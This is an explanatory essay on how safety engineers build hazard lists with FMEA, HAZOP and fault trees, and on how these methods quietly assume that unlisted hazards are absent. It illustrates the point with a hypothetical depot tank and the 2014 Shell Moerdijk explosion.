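# Hazard lists in safety engineering and the assumption that unlisted hazards are absent

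## What does it mean to treat an unlisted hazard as absent?

Safety engineers try to keep systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and power stations from harming people, and much of their daily work is making lists. Before a system goes into service, they list the ways it could do damage, decide what to do about each one, and then judge whether the whole system is acceptably safe. Some methods list broken parts, while others list dangerous states of the whole plant. Here, "hazard list" means any such list used to argue that a system is safe.

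In many industries that argument is set out in a document called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

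Three more terms need defining, and a hypothetical storage tank that lorries fill with a toxic liquid can illustrate them all. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as a spill. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. A full tank with its inlet open is a hazard, because the liquid will spill if the lorry's pump is still running. A cause is an event or condition that brings the hazard about, such as a jammed valve, and one hazard can have many causes. In *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn against confusing hazards with their causes. For example, brake failure is a cause, and the hazard is that the aircraft leaves the runway. They argue that analysts who name components when identifying hazards easily overlook less obvious causes later.

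The word "can" in the definition of a hazard affects which states count as hazards. Leveson's 1995 definition required a hazard to lead "inevitably" to an accident in bad enough surroundings, and Ladkin (1998) tested this with a toy system. Three objects each move from position 1 to 2 to 3, one move at a time. The first two form the system, the third is its environment, and the loss occurs when they are at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. From 1, 1 and 3, one move produces the loss, but an equally likely move leads elsewhere. The accident is therefore not inevitable, and the system's state (1, 1) does not count as a hazard. Even a complete list of hazards under this definition would miss this route to the accident. Using "can" instead would include the state, but it would also include many others, since any aircraft in flight can crash. Leveson and Thomas sensibly count only states that the designers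 want to prevent.

### The closed-world assumption

A traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in an airline's timetable concludes that there is none. The timetable does not state this, so the traveller is assuming that whatever it does not list or imply is false. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, a paper on answering questions by computer, Reiter (1977, published 1978) called this rule the closed-world assumption and summarised it as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". Formally, if a database does not prove a simple positive statement P(c), the reasoner adds "not P(c)" to the database.

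The alternative is the open-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as unknown. Reiter illustrates the difference with a table of four teachers, a to d, and their students, in which student B is paired with a and b. Under the open-world assumption, we can't conclude that any of the teachers does not teach B, because the table contains no negative statements. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B, which is also how a school secretary would read the table. Open-world reasoning is more cautious, but it requires someone to write down every negative fact, and these far outnumber the positive ones.

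Treating whatever is unlisted as false is justified only for someone who knows everything about the subject. Reiter makes this explicit in *On Reasoning by Default*, a survey of such rules, when he returns to the timetable example: if it were unknown whether Air Canada flew direct from Vancouver to Chicago, nobody could justifiably conclude from a missing entry that it did not. Real timetables meet this condition because the airline that compiles the timetable also decides which flights exist. Engineers who compile a hazard list do not decide which hazards a tank has, so their list can be incomplete even if they make no clerical error.

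Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls a related assumption domain closure, meaning that the individuals named in the database are all the individuals there are. Hazard lists rely on both this and the closed-world assumption. An engineer makes the closed-world assumption when she concludes that two liquids in the depot's inventory don't react dangerously because she has recorded no such reaction. If she considers only the liquids in the inventory, she is also assuming domain closure, in this case that no lorry will ever bring another liquid.

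The rule can even contradict what people know. Suppose a database's only statement about P is "a or b has property P". The database proves neither P(a) nor P(b), so the rule adds the denial of both, which makes the database inconsistent. The same thing can happen at a depot when operators smell vapour and know that it comes from one of two pipe joints, but not which one. If they log only confirmed leaks, the log lists neither joint, and the rule implies that neither leaks. Reiter proved that a consistent database of Horn clauses (statements with at most one positive part) stays consistent under the rule, but what people notice in a plant can't always be written as Horn clauses.

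John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, met the same difficulty in reasoning about actions. A rowboat will carry people across a river if it has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. McCarthy points out in *Circumscription* that however many conditions one adds, somebody can always think of another, and he calls this the qualification problem. He proposes conjecturing that nothing prevents the crossing except what follows from the known facts. In a puzzle the conjecture is safe, because by convention there are no unmentioned leaks or bridges. On a real river bank, McCarthy adds, one would treat it as a hypothesis. A depot is much more like the river bank than the puzzle, so the absence of unlisted hazards there is also a hypothesis.

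### The unwritten premise

An argument from a hazard list has a simple form. Call the list L.

1. The engineers have controlled every hazard on L.
2. Every hazard of the system is on L.

Therefore the engineers have controlled every hazard of the system.

The conclusion follows from the two premises together, but not from premise 1 alone. Suppose the tank has two hazards, overfilling and the mixing of liquids that react with each other, and L contains only overfilling, which the engineers have dealt with perfectly. Premise 1 is then true but the conclusion is false, and further work on overfilling will not change that. Premise 2 is the claim that L is complete. If nobody states it, the closed-world assumption supplies it by treating any hazard not on L as absent.

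Even a good standard can show the gap between all hazards and those identified. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard requires contractors to identify "all hazards", from all credible causes, within the agreed scope, and later to evaluate the risk to life from "all identified hazards". These are the same hazards only if the contractor has found them all. The ministry also wants evidence that the safety requirements are complete, which includes checking whether they fully address the hazards they derive from. A project could pass this check with a hazard missing from its list. The standard makes some provision for such gaps, since a contractor who finds a safety requirement with no hazard behind it may have to go back and look for the missing one.

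The argument can fail even when every component of the tank works. A controller shuts the inlet valve when sensor A shows the tank 90% full. A separate trip, a device used only to stop filling in an emergency, shuts a second valve when sensor B shows 95%. No single broken sensor or valve can disable both shutoffs. But both sensors calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, which equals the liquid's density times the strength of gravity times the depth. The designers calibrated both sensors for one density.

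Now a lorry brings a liquid that is 20% less dense. Each sensor shows 0.8 times the true level, so a full tank reads 80%. The controller would act only at a true level of 112.5% (90 divided by 0.8), and the trip only at about 119%, so the tank overflows with both valves open. No component has failed, since the sensors measured the pressure correctly and the valves would have closed on command.

The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* describes a similar case, a pressure tank with two relief vents. A computer opens one and an operator opens the other, but both depend on the same pressure sensor, so neither vent opens if the sensor reads too low. A second sensor would largely fix that problem, but it would not help the storage tank, whose two channels share an assumption about density. Because an assumption is not a part, working through a list of parts does not particularly prompt engineers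 to write it down.

Real machines can also cause trouble when nothing has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, which worked as intended, and nobody could drive the cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes such interactions, among components that all work as their designers intended, as a growing source of losses.

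Premise 2 requires only that L contain every real hazard. The argument still holds if L also contains things that could never happen, which allows a different approach called conservative coverage. This means protection or analysis that includes every way the harm can really occur, even if it also includes some ways it cannot. A possibility that nobody has established or ruled out counts as absent under the closed-world assumption but as present under conservative coverage.

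At the depot, the engineers could stop listing the products they expect and instead require protection that works for any liquid with at least 70% of the design density. A full tank of the lightest such liquid reads 70%, so a trip that relies on pressure would have to act by then, leaving 30% of the tank unused on every ordinary delivery. The engineers would still need a completeness claim, but it would be a claim about a bound, namely that no lorry brings anything lighter. They could support it with facts about chemistry and about who is allowed through the gate, without having to trust that they remembered every product.

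In *What We Know We Do Not Know*, Ebrahimi, Hänninen, Lundqvist and colleagues apply a related idea to safety documents. They read the documents as an open world, enumerate every feasible way of filling in what is left unstated, and check the results. For a simplified seatbelt-warning system, they report a coverage gap of 40.9%. Many states that the specification classed as safe contained latent hazards, in part because it did not distinguish sensors from actuators. One small case is weak evidence of the usual size of the gap, and an enumeration like this covers only the possibilities that its vocabulary can express.

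### What can be missing

Omissions from a hazard list come in three kinds, and they damage the argument in different places.

Premise 2 is false if the list omits a whole hazard, for example because nobody at the depot has thought of liquids that react with each other.

A hazard can also be on the list while one of its causes is missing. In the tank example, any competent engineer will list overfilling, but the lighter liquid is missing from the causes. Premise 2 still holds, but premise 1 fails because the engineers had controlled overfilling only against the causes they had listed. Premise 1 therefore depends on a smaller completeness claim, about causes. Omissions are probably more common among causes than among hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten abstractly worded hazards for a whole system, partly because omissions are harder to see in a long, detailed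 list. Reviewers can keep ten hazards in mind, but the number of causes has no such limit.

Finally, a hazard can be listed but underrated. The depot's list includes "wrong liquid delivered", but somebody has judged it too unlikely to act on, and nobody has fitted a density meter. Premise 1 is false again, but because of a wrong estimate rather than the closed-world assumption, since nothing is missing from either list. A critical reader can catch this mistake by disputing the written estimate, whereas an unlisted hazard has no estimate to dispute. McCarthy makes much the same point against people who would deal with the unmentioned bridge by calling it improbable. We usually settle on the normal reading of a situation before we have thought of the bridge, so we can't yet assign it a probability.

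### Lists that their authors know to be incomplete

Few safety engineers would accept premise 2 if asked. *What is System Safety?* reports that hazard analysts widely believe there is no real way to tell whether they have found every hazard. The chapter disagrees slightly, because some ways of enumerating hazards do sometimes allow this, but it still advises analysts to stay open to having missed something important. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a hazard log as a "continually updated" record. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to find new hazards in later steps of an analysis and go back to revise the list. It can therefore seem that nobody holds the closed-world assumption.

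People can treat unlisted hazards as absent without believing that they are. The depot does this in running the tank if it sets the trip, trains the drivers and accepts deliveries exactly as it would if its hazard list were complete, whatever its engineers say about unlisted hazards. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes this pattern, in which people acknowledge that there are unknown unknowns but, short of time and money, assess only the doubts they are aware of.

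Even those doubts can go unspoken. Leong and colleagues open with an imagined meeting before a flight trial, where a junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too much to do but keeps quiet, unsure whether the worry matters for safety. An engineer who leaves a margin for the unknown, or fits protection that works whatever the cause, does act on the belief that the list is incomplete, and to that extent does not treat unlisted hazards as absent.

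Constantly revising the list doesn't help either, because closed-world reasoning has always allowed for revision. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, but it can invalidate one drawn by default, which is why logicians call default reasoning non-monotonic. When the airline adds a flight to the timetable, for example, we must withdraw the conclusion that there is no such flight. Reiter gives the example of a travel consultant, in effect a computer program, that assumes a customer starts from Palo Alto and plans the trip from there. If the customer turns out to be starting from Los Angeles, the program must undo the first leg and possibly the last, so it needs a record of which conclusions rested on which assumption. The depot could similarly note on each approval that it depends on the list having been complete on that date, which would at least put premise 2 in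 writing.

The consultant still made the assumption and planned on it. A depot that updates its hazard log every month does the same, because it runs the tank on the current list between updates. A customer can correct the consultant by mentioning Los Angeles before anybody buys a ticket, but the depot may not learn about the lighter liquid until it overflows the tank.

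## How do FMEA and HAZOP build their lists, and what do they leave out?

Engineers usually build a hazard list by following a procedure that takes them through the design piece by piece, rather than working from memory. Two of the oldest procedures are still among the most widely used. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components and list how each can fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the process and lists how it can depart from what the designers intended. Both methods help people find many problems they would miss if they relied on memory. But in both, people decide which parts, failures and intentions to start from, and the procedure does not alert them when they leave one out.

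### Failures, part by part

FMEA began in the American military. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025), an article on hazard analysis in the process industries, traces it to a 1949 procedure. Aerospace companies later made it a routine part of design. A later military standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, describes the result as a record of "all probable failures in a system within specified ground rules". This definition leaves out failures considered improbable and those outside the ground rules.

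The analysts first settle the ground rules: what the system is for, where its boundary runs and how finely to divide it. Then they take each component in turn and

1. name one way in which it can fail, called a failure mode;
2. trace the effect, first on the parts nearby and then on the whole system;
3. note how somebody would detect the failure and what would compensate for it;
4. grade how severe the final effect is; and
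5. change the design if the result is unacceptable.

Analysts who also rank the failures by importance call the work FMECA, where the C stands for criticality.

Suppose the depot's engineers apply this to the tank's two shutoffs, the controller that relies on sensor A and the emergency trip that relies on sensor B. Some of their rows might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the tank | Verdict |
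|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | Reads low | Controller leaves the inlet valve open at 90% | Trip shuts the second valve at 95%, no spill | Acceptable |
| Sensor A | Reads high | Controller shuts the inlet valve early | Tank only partly full, delivery late | Acceptable |
| Controller | Sends no command | Inlet valve stays open | Trip shuts the second valve at 95%, no spill | Acceptable |
| Inlet valve | Sticks open | Liquid keeps flowing at 90% | Trip shuts the second valve at 95%, no spill | Acceptable |
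| Sensor B | Reads low | Trip would not act at 95% | Controller has already shut the inlet valve, no spill | Acceptable if staff test the trip |
| Second valve | Sticks open | Trip has no effect | Controller has already shut the inlet valve, no spill | Acceptable if staff test the valve |

No row ends in a spill, yet the tank still overflows when a lorry brings the lighter liquid.

That liquid appears in none of the rows because the component column lists only sensors, valves and electronics. The engineers could have added it, along with the driver and the calibration sheet, but they would have needed a reason to suspect it mattered. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance recommends the method for detailed analysis of hardware, and the tank's hardware has no fault.

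Analysts can also overlook a way for a listed part to fail. For a valve, they will write "sticks open", "sticks closed" and "leaks". A valve that slams shut too fast can send a pressure surge back along the filling hose and burst it, but they will leave this out unless someone in the room remembers such surges. Even organisations with long experience of the method find important failures late. Aerospace Corporation's *Space Vehicle Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (2009) exists because critical failures and single failures with no backup had surprised American space programmes during testing or in orbit.

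On the other hand, an entry can cover more than the analyst had in mind. "Reads low" defines a failure by its effect. It covers a blocked pressure port, a drifting calibration, and causes that nobody at the depot has heard of, because the rest of the row depends only on the displayed level being lower than the true one. This is a strength of FMEA, since a short list of effects can stand for an open-ended set of causes. Read this way, "sensor A reads low" covers even the lighter liquid. The mistake comes later in the row, where the analyst has written that the trip acts at 95%, which is false because the same liquid makes sensor B read low too.

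### One failure at a time

To catch that, an analyst has to consider both sensors reading low together, and FMEA normally considers failures one at a time. The UK Ministry of Defence says the method is primarily used to verify that no single component failure can cause a catastrophic system failure. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a handbook on reliability and maintainability, states that analysts can use FMECA only for single-point failures.

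FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, largely because there are too many combinations to review. A plant with 200 components and three failure modes for each has 600 single failures, each of which needs a row. It also has 19,900 pairs of components (200 × 199 ÷ 2), and each pair has nine combinations of failure modes, which makes 179,100 pairs of failures. If a row takes ten minutes, the single failures take 100 hours, while the pairs take almost 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of one person's work. There are more than 35 million combinations of three failures.

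Checking every pair is feasible for a small system. The tank's shutoff equipment has only six parts (two sensors, the controller, the trip unit and two valves). With three failure modes each, they yield 135 pairs, which an engineer could work through in a few days. One pair is "sensor A reads low and sensor B reads low", and its effect is a spill. An engineer who filled in that row would discover the overflow without having thought of a lighter liquid.

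She might still do nothing about it, because two sensors failing in the same direction during the same delivery looks like a remote coincidence if their failures are independent. Whether it is fair to assume independence is a matter for the probability calculations in a fault tree. Miller and Lakhani report that teams often dismiss severe scenarios as "double jeopardy" because they assume that several independent things would have to go wrong at once. They object that catastrophic accidents have rarely had a single initiating event.

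### Deviations from the design intent

HAZOP grew out of work at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company. According to Miller and Lakhani, three people there met regularly for several months in 1963 to review the design of a new phenol plant. They called the method an operability study, and the safety engineer Trevor Kletz introduced the name HAZOP twenty years later. Its use grew rapidly after the United States adopted a process safety standard in 1992. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers call the method the primary way to generate accident scenarios for process plants, and FMEA a supplement that adds information on equipment failures.

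A HAZOP team usually includes people from several disciplines and an independent leader. They use a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments to divide it into sections called nodes, such as the line from the lorry's coupling to the tank. For each node they state the design intent, which might be "transfer the agreed product from the lorry to the tank and stop at 90% full". They then list the parameters that describe the process there, such as flow, level, pressure, temperature and composition, and combine each with a standard set of guide words.

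| Guide word | Meaning | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designers intended happens | No flow, because the hose has a blockage |
| More | A quantity is too high | More level, so the tank overfills |
| Less | A quantity is too low | Less flow, because the pump runs slowly |
| As well as | Something happens in addition | Water arrives with the product |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
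| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid runs back towards the lorry |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | A different liquid arrives |

Each meaningful combination is a deviation. For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences, notes existing safeguards and decides whether to recommend anything more.

HAZOP is slow work. A plant with 40 nodes, five parameters and seven guide words yields 1,400 prompts, although some, such as "reverse temperature", mean little. At five minutes each, they would take about 117 hours. Pasman and Rogers say the sessions are so tiring that teams are usually advised to meet for only half of each day. At four hours per meeting, this plant would need about 29 meetings.

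### Do the guide words cover everything?

HAZOP has a claim to completeness that FMEA lacks, because every possible deviation from the design intent at a node falls under at least one guide word. "No" means that nothing intended happens, "more" and "less" mean that a quantity is wrong, "as well as" means that something extra happens, "part of" means that only some of the intention is achieved, and "reverse" means that the opposite happens. "Other than" covers any remaining deviation.

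The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the last guide word, "other than". Adding "anything else" to any list makes it exhaustive. A hazard list for a tank that reads "overfilling, fire, anything else" omits nothing, but it doesn't identify the other hazards that engineers need to protect against. "Other than" is more useful because the team has to consider it separately for each parameter of each node, which narrows the search. The team must still think of a particular thing that could happen instead.

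In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues report on a survey of ten offshore operating companies in the 1990s. They say HAZOP considers a highly complete set of deviations, and so has the potential to find a highly complete set of hazards. Whether a team finds them depends, they argue, on how skilfully it interprets the guide words, some of which are catch-alls that are hard to apply fully. A team that has considered every deviation may also fail to recognise a cause or consequence of one of them.

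HAZOP's completeness also depends on how the team has written down the design intent. If the intent for the filling line is "transfer the agreed product", and the supplier changes the recipe so that the same product is lighter, then strictly nothing has deviated. If the team had written "transfer liquid of density 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre", the lighter batch would count as "less density". The guide words generate departures from the stated intent, so they can't reveal a danger in the intent itself or in something nobody thought to state.

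### "Composition, other than" at the depot

Suppose the team reaches the filling line and the leader reads out "composition, other than". There are at least two ways in which a competent team could complete the row:

| | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that finds the overflow | Supplier sends a lighter liquid | Both sensors show 0.8 of the true level, and the tank overflows with both valves open | None | Fit a level gauge that does not depend on density |
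| Team that passes over it | Driver brings the wrong product | Contaminated stock | Gate staff check the delivery note | None |

The second team has not been careless. Contamination is the obvious concern when the wrong liquid goes into a tank, and they have named a real safeguard against it. To find the overflow, someone needs to know that the level sensors actually measure pressure, and to connect that fact with a discussion about chemistry. The instrument engineer may know it but be distracted, or may have missed that morning's session.

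The team will get another chance when it considers "level, more", where the overflow is the deviation and the lighter liquid would be one of its causes. Rushton and colleagues consider this redundancy a strength, since the same scenario can come up at several points in a study, but they add that it makes the meetings tedious, which can reduce people's interest in proposing causes. Both chances also depend on the same knowledge about the sensors, so a team that lacks it will probably miss the scenario twice. At "level, more", the team will write down a stuck valve and a broken sensor, note that an independent trip protects against both, and move on.

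The written record may not show what a team discussed. A small minority of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed recorded only the items that led to an action, while some others made an entry for every guide word. The shorter kind of record would omit the second team's discussion, so a later reader couldn't tell whether the team had considered a different liquid and dismissed it or had never raised the subject.

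Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to automate some of this work. A typical program models how a change in one part of the plant affects the others, and traces each deviation through that model. Pasman and Rogers review many of these systems. They report that people judged only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios generated by one system, HAZID, to be correct and useful, though other developers claim much better results. They also cite a warning from Kletz, who admired some of this work, that a serious hazard can depend on a condition that is not on the diagram but that someone on the team happens to know. At the depot, the density of the next delivery is such a condition.

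### The reaction that Shell considered impossible

In late May 2014, Shell shut down a plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands to replace the catalyst pellets in two reactors. On the evening of 3 June, operators were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that the plant also used as a raw material. At 22:48 one reactor exploded, and about 20 seconds later so did a separation vessel connected to the other reactor. The blast and the burning pellets injured two contractors working nearby, and investigators found debris 800 metres away. DutchNews' *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant* (2019) reported that a court later fined Shell €2.5 million for safety and environmental breaches connected with the explosion and a later chemical leak.

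The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), identifies the direct cause of the explosions as a reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst. Where the catalyst pellets had stayed dry, no liquid carried the heat away, so the reaction sped up and set off others that released gas. Shell's staff had not foreseen this because they believed ethylbenzene would not react in this process.

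They had some evidence for that belief. In 1977, while developing the process, Shell heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst used at the time and observed no reaction. The pellets in that test were fully submerged, as they would be in the type of reactor that Shell first built at Moerdijk. From then on, the Board found, the company treated ethylbenzene as inert under all process conditions, a much stronger claim than the test supported. The company was treating a reaction that nobody had observed as impossible, which is closed-world reasoning, and extending that conclusion to conditions that nobody had tested.

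Shell then changed both the reactor design and the catalyst. For the second Moerdijk plant, designed from 1996, it chose trickle-bed reactors, in which liquid runs down over the pellets in a thin film and can leave some of them dry. The original catalyst contained less than 0.2% hexavalent chromium, which helps the catalyst give up oxygen to substances such as ethylbenzene. The batch for 2014 contained up to about 5%. The supplier's safety data sheet listed the new figure, but Shell apparently did not notice it, and a risk screening that year was based on the assumption that the new catalyst behaved like the old one.

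Two short English summaries mostly blame these changes. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the new catalyst as a critical factor and says the original proved inert in 1977. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, similarly says that plant changes and an improved catalyst made the old assumption invalid. But according to an appendix to the Board's report, ethylbenzene also reacted with the original catalyst when Shell ran laboratory tests after the accident. The assumption had therefore been false from the beginning, and repeating the original test under the new reactor's conditions could have revealed this years before the catalyst changed.

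### How the belief shaped the later studies

In 1997 Shell carried out what it called a Desk Safety Review of the unit, although HAZOP was among the methods available. The reviewers examined failures during production and during the reduction phase, when hydrogen prepares the fresh catalyst for use. They did not examine the warm-up before reduction because they did not consider it risky. The plant's safety report, required from 2000, contained ten accident scenarios, none of them a reactor explosion.

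In 2010 and 2011 the company carried out a Reactive Hazard Assessment, a study to identify unwanted chemical reactions. Nobody asked whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst, even though ethylbenzene's safety data sheet included a warning about violent reactions with strong oxidisers. The team did ask whether hydrogen might react with the ethylbenzene during the reduction phase. They decided that it would not and, according to the Board, deleted the question from the document because they had answered it.

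KIVI's *Boom what happened* reports a talk by Marion den Hollander, a Shell safety engineer, who explained that the company had left the reaction out of its experiments on runaway hazards because it considered the liquid inert. Each study thus started from the 1977 conclusion and excluded the reaction on that basis. Its absence from the later studies could then look like further evidence of safety, although none of them had tested for it.

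In April 2010, a sister plant at Nanhai in China had a runaway reaction after operators had warmed its reactors, and temperatures reached at least 685°C. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed hydrogen leaking through a valve and did not examine the operators' idea. The Board suggests several possible reasons for this, including the belief that ethylbenzene was inert. If that was a reason, the investigators overlooked the best evidence against the belief because they already held it.

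FMEA looks for ways components can fail, so it would probably have done little to reveal the danger at Shell Moerdijk. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels themselves burst. One automatic device, for example, worked as designed when it closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare system, but this trapped the gas that was building up in the reactors.

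A HAZOP of the warm-up might have done better. The prompt "less flow" should have led a team to ask what would happen if too little nitrogen passed through the reactor, since the nitrogen helped to spread the liquid over the pellets. On the night of the explosion the flow was about 240 kilograms per hour, against a design value of 475. But Shell calculated afterwards that proper wetting needed about 1,700, so even the design flow would have been far too low, and HAZOP guide words only prompt a team to consider departures from the design intention. A team that did think of dry pellets would still have had to work out the consequence, and might well have written "none" because hydrogen was absent and ethylbenzene was on record as inert.

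### What teams still miss

In 2025, Miller and Lakhani, both safety consultants, published a list of ten common omissions, several of which also occurred at Moerdijk. Teams fail to include records of changes to the plant, so nobody examines the risks those changes bring. They discuss earlier incidents without writing them down, so the next team has to start afresh. They also pay too little attention to human error and to outside events such as power cuts. The article gives no figures for how often these omissions occur.

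Some omissions occur because a team starts to describe a scenario but doesn't finish. Many analyses, for instance, stop at "potential overpressurization". That phrase covers both a vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure, which may only bulge, and one at 3.5 times, which will almost certainly burst. Safeguards can also introduce hazards. A rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts to relieve excess pressure. If it has a pinhole leak, gas can collect on the far side and push back against it, preventing it from bursting when it should. A team that has already listed the disk as a safeguard may see no reason to examine it again.

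Start-up has no entry of its own among the ten, although other writers on process safety have worried about it for decades. Rushton and colleagues found that some companies studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately while others included them in the study of normal operation, and considered some procedures deficient for this reason. More recently, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues still listed applying HAZOP and FMEA across different operating modes among the significant challenges for both methods in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*.

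HAZOP teams still tend to neglect start-up, partly because the diagram looks the same in every mode and the most natural design intent to write beside it is the one for steady production. To cover start-up properly, a team would have to go through the nodes again for each step, which would add many meetings to an already long series. Fewer people can help, too, because few have much experience of rare operations. At Moerdijk, operators restarted the unit after a catalyst change only once every three or four years, and neither the control-room operator nor the team leader on duty had done it before.

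For severe scenarios, Miller and Lakhani advise teams to spend less effort on finding the initiating cause, and to assume that the event happens and work out how to detect it and limit the damage. In their example, a compressor vibrates until it leaks, and a team that cannot name any cause for the vibration can still recommend vibration sensors and gas detectors. At Moerdijk, the same approach would have meant assuming a runaway in the reactors, whatever started it, and asking whether the pressure relief could limit it. The Board found that the designers had fitted no pressure relief capable of this, because they had assumed that a runaway was impossible during normal production.

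## What does a fault tree's probability leave out?

FMEA and HAZOP produce lists of what can go wrong, but operators and regulators usually also want to know how likely the harm is. Engineers often answer with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, *Fault Tree Analysis*, traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers used it in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. Engineers can calculate the probability of the unwanted event from the probabilities of the individual faults. The calculation covers only the faults on the diagram, so, like a hazard list, it depends on the claim that nothing relevant has been left out, although this is harder to see in a single number than in a table.

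### From the spill back to its causes

Engineers call the unwanted event the top event. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, advises choosing it carefully, because a very general event makes the analysis unmanageable and a very specific one makes it too narrow. For the storage tank, a suitable top event is "the tank overflows during a fill".

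Below the top event the analyst draws gates, which show how faults combine. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The tank overflows only if both shutoffs fail, which calls for an AND gate. Each shutoff has three parts and fails if any of them does, which calls for an OR gate:

- Tank overflows (AND)
  - First shutoff fails (OR)
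    - Sensor A reads low
    - Controller sends no command
    - Inlet valve sticks open
  - Second shutoff fails (OR)
    - Sensor B reads low
    - Trip unit sends no command
    - Second valve sticks open

The six faults at the bottom are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. "Sensor A reads low" could have branches for a blocked port or a drifting calibration, but Vesely and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where failure data exist.

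A cut set is a combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has nine minimal cut sets, each with one fault from the first shutoff and one from the second. FMEA usually skips such pairs of failures, and the engineers found these nine without checking all 135 pairs.

### Putting numbers on the tree

The probability that a sensor is faulty depends on how often it fails and how soon somebody notices. Suppose that once in 25 years, on average, a sensor develops a fault that makes it read low, and staff test it every six months. The fault will go unnoticed for about three months on average, so the sensor reads low about 1% of the time, or in 1 fill in 100.

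If the faults in a cut set are independent, the probability of the cut set is the product of their probabilities. For the two sensors this is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The analyst then adds up the cut sets:

P(top event) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

where Qᵢ is the probability of the i-th minimal cut set. If the controller, the trip unit and each valve fail in 1 fill in 1,000, the nine products add up to 1.44 in 10,000. The exact answer is about 1.435, because the sum counts some fills twice, namely those in which two cut sets occur together. According to Vesely and colleagues, the sum is generally within 10% of the true value when the result is below 0.1, and any error is on the conservative side.

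The two sensors account for most of the total, so we can leave the valves and electronics out of the example. The tree then gives a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 1 fill in 1,000 a lorry brings the lighter liquid, which defeats both shutoffs, so that the tank overflows every time. In the other 999 fills the tree is right. The true probability is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0010999

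or about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the tree's figure. Nothing is wrong with the sensor data or the multiplication.

### A missing cause or a false independence

One could instead say that the engineers were wrong to treat the sensors as independent. With the light liquid included, each sensor reads low in about 110 of 10,000 fills, and in 11 of those the other sensor reads low too. The chance that B reads low when A does is therefore about 1 in 10, not the 1 in 100 used in the tree.

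Engineers can allow for shared causes without naming them, by assuming that some fraction of each sensor's faults affects both at once. A fraction of one tenth would give a probability of 10.8 in 10,000, which is close to the truth, while one hundredth would give only 2 in 10,000. The tree doesn't show which fraction is right, so engineers would have to take it from experience with similar equipment.

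Vesely and colleagues warn that dependence between faults can put the true probability far above the calculated one. In that case, they advise, the results are useful for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. That is good advice when the dependence affects all the designs alike, but comparisons can also go wrong, as four versions of the tank show:

| Design | Tree's figure, per 10,000 fills | True figure, per 10,000 fills |
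|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 11 |
| Each sensor half as likely to develop a fault | 0.25 | 10.2 |
| A third pressure sensor with its own valve | 0.01 | 10 |
| Sensor B replaced by an equally reliable gauge that does not depend on density | 1 | 1.1 |

Engineers relying on the tree would buy the third pressure sensor, which would reduce the tank's risk by about 9%, although the tree would show a hundredfold reduction. They would see no reason to buy the other gauge, which would reduce the risk tenfold.

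### A lower bound where a safety claim needs an upper one

The tank illustrates a general point about fault trees with only AND and OR gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga call such trees coherent, which means that if some set of faults causes the top event, any larger set that includes those faults causes it too. A newly discovered cause, entered under an OR gate, therefore adds ways for the top event to happen and takes none away. If K is the event that at least one listed cut set occurs and U is the event that an unlisted one does, then

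P(K or U) ≥ P(K).

If everything on the tree is correct, the calculated figure is a lower bound on the probability of harm, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. To conclude from the tree's 1 in 10,000 that no more than 2 fills in 10,000 end in a spill, an engineer must also establish that the unlisted causes add at most 1 in 10,000. Better data about the sensors would not establish this.

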